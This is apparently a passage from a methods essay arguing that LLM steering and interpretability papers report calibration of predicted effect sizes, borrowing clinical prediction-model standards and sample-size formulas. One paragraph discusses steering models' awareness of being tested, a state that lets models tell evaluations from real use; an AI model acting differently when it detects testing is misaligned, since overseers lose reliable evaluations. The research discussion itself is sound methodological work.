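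The slope alone can also mislead. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 new patients, the slope was 0.93, close to the ideal, but 23% more tumours were malignant than the model had predicted. Van Calster and colleagues therefore consider a full calibration plot essential, along with measures of ranking and clinical usefulness and a plot of the predicted probabilities.

### What interventions can confirm

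Another reason to state a number is that an experiment can show it to be wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a test of an explanation must be able to refute it. Their main example is an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. An attribution graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the "Texas" feature had played no part in the answer, replacing it should not have changed the answer.

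Šekrst and Geld propose giving an explanation credit in proportion to how many of its predictions about such changes are correct, and demanding more evidence when acting on a wrong explanation would do more harm. Predictions of size suit this approach because they rule out more outcomes than predictions of direction do. In another experiment they discuss, researchers steered a model toward ending a line of verse with "mouse" instead of "rabbit", and it did so about half the time. Unless a rate was predicted beforehand, readers can't tell how well this result supports the explanation.

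Even an accurate forecast of a steering effect can leave open what the steered state represents. Researchers have steered models towards and away from awareness of being tested, and their measure of this awareness moved as expected. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state recording only that a prompt looks artificial would respond the same way. The experiment therefore shows that some state distinguishes tests from real use, but not that the state is a belief about being tested. Predicting the size of the effect would help decide between these explanations only if they implied different sizes.

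*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) similarly distinguishes validating a result from identifying its cause. Steering with a feature can show that the feature affects behaviour, but not that it is one of the model's basic units, even if the slope is 1.

### Reporting standards

Medical researchers already have a detailed standard for reporting predictions. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out 27 main items for studies that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models. Authors should, among other things:

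- justify the sample size
- specify every measure and plot they used to evaluate the model
- report performance with confidence intervals
- describe any recalibration
- say where readers can find the study protocol, or that there wasn't one.

A model should be evaluated on data that wasn't used to train or tune it. The checklist names calibration as an example of what to evaluate, but it covers only reporting and doesn't prescribe methods. So even in medicine, the checklist doesn't strictly require a calibration slope.

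Reporting is often incomplete even where a standard exists. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of 75 sepsis studies, found a usable measure of ranking in 64 but calibration in only 38. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia*, a review of muscle-loss predictions, 10 of 28 studies assessed calibration and none met every applicable TRIPOD+AI item. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found average reporting adherence of 34% across 53 studies, and 28% among those that used machine learning. Some of the reviewed studies probably came out before the 2024 TRIPOD+AI checklist, so these figures don't measure its effect.

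Several interpretability researchers have proposed standards that would help with calibration, though they don't directly require it. Pres and colleagues want steering evaluations to use open-ended text, account for the model's probabilities, allow comparison between behaviours and include a baseline. They also recommend that authors state what the steered text must be like for steering to count as a success or a failure, which is close to recommending a prediction, though not necessarily a numerical one.

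Asiaee (2026) focuses on uncertainty in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. In his checklist, he asks authors to describe the prompts, the interventions and the score they averaged, and to give intervals as well as estimates. Authors who scan many components should correct for this or warn that their intervals are optimistic. If they test likely failures more often as they go, they should reweight the results so that the average still describes the original set of interventions.

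Lin and Liu ask authors to say whether they are making a causal claim, list the assumptions behind it, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on these assumptions. They report the same result from an audit of 30 papers, but its coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which are a poor guide to a paper's sections.

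*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) audited 186 claims and found gaps between the language of some claims and the evidence for them, but it warns against treating the rate of such gaps as proof that the findings are untrustworthy. By the same reasoning, a paper that doesn't report a calibration slope may still be right about which features matter.

### Objections and replies

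Many methods claim only to rank interventions or pick out a few for testing. Ong and colleagues, for instance, present their forecasts as predictions of direction and relative order, so it would be unfair to criticise them for getting sizes wrong. But readers may still treat a score as an effect size. Authors can prevent this by saying that the score has no units and by evaluating it only as a ranking.

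A second objection is that most steering papers make no numerical prediction, so they have nothing to calibrate. It is true that most make none, and inventing one just to fill in a form would be pointless. But recommending a vector and coefficient usually implies that they will work about as well for the next user. Researchers can test this by treating the effect on the tuning prompts as a prediction of the effect on new ones. This gives a prediction error for each vector and, with dozens of vectors, a slope relating observed to predicted effects.

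Measurement can also take a lot of work. Ong and colleagues used 128,000 answers per model. A study of one behaviour needs far fewer, and if researchers already plan to run the interventions, writing down the predictions first adds little work. A few exact measurements may also help correct the remaining forecasts.

Asiaee found that some averages take few runs to establish. He restored 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small while the model chose between two names, and measured how much of its normal behaviour returned. After 102 runs, he could conclude with 95% confidence that the average recovery was at least 90%, whereas a simpler statistical method needed 1,875 runs. His method also remains valid if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop early.

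The 102 runs give only one average, but a calibration slope needs observed effects from many different interventions. Asiaee also capped recovery at 100%, so an intervention that overshot by 50% would count the same as one that matched exactly. The cap suits his question, but a calibration study should keep the uncapped effects.

The most serious objection is that a slope depends on the measure and on which interventions the researchers choose. Asiaee's results show how much such choices can matter. He tested whether a compressed image classifier still gave the same answers as the original after he swapped some of their internal activations. One compressed network agreed with the original 99% of the time when he swapped each unit with probability 0.1, but 69% of the time when he raised the probability to 0.5.

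Choosing more varied interventions can improve the slope without making the forecasts more accurate. In the earlier example of noisy predictions, the true effects and the noise each had a variance of 1, which gave a slope of 0.5. If the researchers add some very strong and very weak vectors that raise the variance of the true effects to 9, the slope becomes 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9, but the typical error is still 1 point.

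Readers therefore shouldn't treat a slope as a fixed property of a method or compare slopes from very different sets of interventions. This doesn't justify leaving the slope out, because correlations depend on the same choices. Authors can describe the interventions, show the range of predictions and report the average error beside the slope.

Finally, a reporting rule might produce boilerplate. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk for their own proposal and suggest that reviewers distinguish statements with real content from perfunctory ones. A calibration report is harder to fill with stock phrases because it consists mostly of numbers. Authors could still choose interventions with easily predicted effects, or write the predictions after seeing the results.

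### A minimal report

The table below is a proposal for papers that predict effect sizes. It is based on the evidence from steering and related methods and is not an existing standard.

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Predictions and exclusion rules, fixed beforehand | Researchers can otherwise adjust them to fit the results |
| Units, behavioural measure and coefficients | Two judges can give the same answers very different scores |
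| Every intervention tried, including failures | The best of many noisy results is usually too high |
| Results on prompts not used for building or tuning | Tuning can make an effect look larger than it is |
| Slope and intercept with 95% intervals, plus a plot | A slope of 0.5 can come from uniform shrinkage or a poor ranking |
| Average absolute error | The slope and intercept can be ideal while single predictions are far off |
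| Share of effects with the right sign | A large error in size matters more if the direction is also wrong |
| The same results for a simple baseline | A complicated method may add little |

Pinto's comparison of chat and agent settings shows why exclusion rules belong on the list. One case on OLMo-2-7B seemed to show the largest rise, 20.4, in the coefficient needed for half the full effect. But the model's agent responses had collapsed at high coefficients, which distorted the fitted curve. Reading the halfway point directly from the data gave a fall of 3.6. Pinto's screening rule excluded the case, and he still reported it. If he had made up the rule after seeing the results, readers would have had more reason to suspect that he chose it to suit his conclusion.

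The baseline should be something a researcher could use without the new method. For effect sizes, the simplest baseline is to always predict the average effect from earlier interventions. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* includes simple baselines, and Ong and colleagues found that one could beat their main forecast at identifying the largest side effects.

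### How many interventions?

Small studies can make perfectly calibrated forecasts look miscalibrated. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. At a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risks on the studies' calibration curves ranged from about 60% to 100%.

For continuous outcomes, which are closer to effect sizes, Archer, Snell and colleagues (2020), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, proposed calculating the sample size from the precision that researchers want. The formula for the slope, which *Prediction of adherence to treatment with statins and anti-platelet drugs* uses for stroke patients, is

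n = b² × (1 − r²) ÷ (SE² × r²) + 1

Here b is the expected slope, r is the correlation between predicted and observed effects, and SE is the standard error the researchers will accept. In a steering study, n would be the number of independent interventions.

Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the predicted and observed effects have equal spreads. The expected slope is then also 0.5, and the formula gives

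SE = √(0.75 ÷ (n − 1))

| Independent interventions | Standard error | 95% interval for the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.17 | 0.5 ± 0.35 (0.15 to 0.85) |
| 102 | 0.086 | 0.5 ± 0.17 (0.33 to 0.67) |

With 27 interventions, the researchers could rule out slopes of 0 and 1, but they could not tell mild shrinkage from severe. Halving the width of the interval around the slope would take about four times as many interventions.

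The number needed also falls sharply as the correlation rises. Riley and colleagues give an example with predictions of back pain, in which the expected slope is 1 and the predictions explain 40% of the variance. Estimating the slope to within 0.15 either way would take 258 patients. By their formula, the same precision would take about 42 interventions at a correlation of 0.9 and more than 1,200 at a correlation of 0.35.

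These figures assume that the interventions are independent. Testing one vector at five coefficients doesn't count as five independent interventions, because the errors are likely to be related. Ong and colleagues measured 52 working vectors on 66 other behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, which gives 3,432 pairs, but many pairs share a vector or a behaviour. With data like this, researchers could calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole vectors and behaviours instead of single pairs. Testing each vector on more prompts makes its observed effect more precise, but doesn't replace testing more vectors.

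### When a ranking or a sign is enough

A ranking is enough when researchers use it only to decide what to measure next. If a researcher ranks 1,000 features, steers with the top 20 and reports the observed effects, errors in the predicted sizes do little harm. The researcher should also test some lower-ranked features to see what the method missed. A ranking needs a reasonable sample, too, since a rank correlation of 0.5 from 27 interventions has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.75.

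A test of signs is enough when the question is only whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. For example, a safety team might need to know whether to look for too many refusals or too few. With 27 independent interventions, someone guessing at random would get 19 or more signs right less than 3% of the time. But if most of the effects are positive, always predicting an increase may do better than chance, so predictions should be compared with that baseline.

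Neither test is enough if someone will rely on the forecast without first measuring the effect, for example to choose a coefficient, judge whether a side effect stays within a limit, or decide whether a gain in one behaviour is worth a loss in another.
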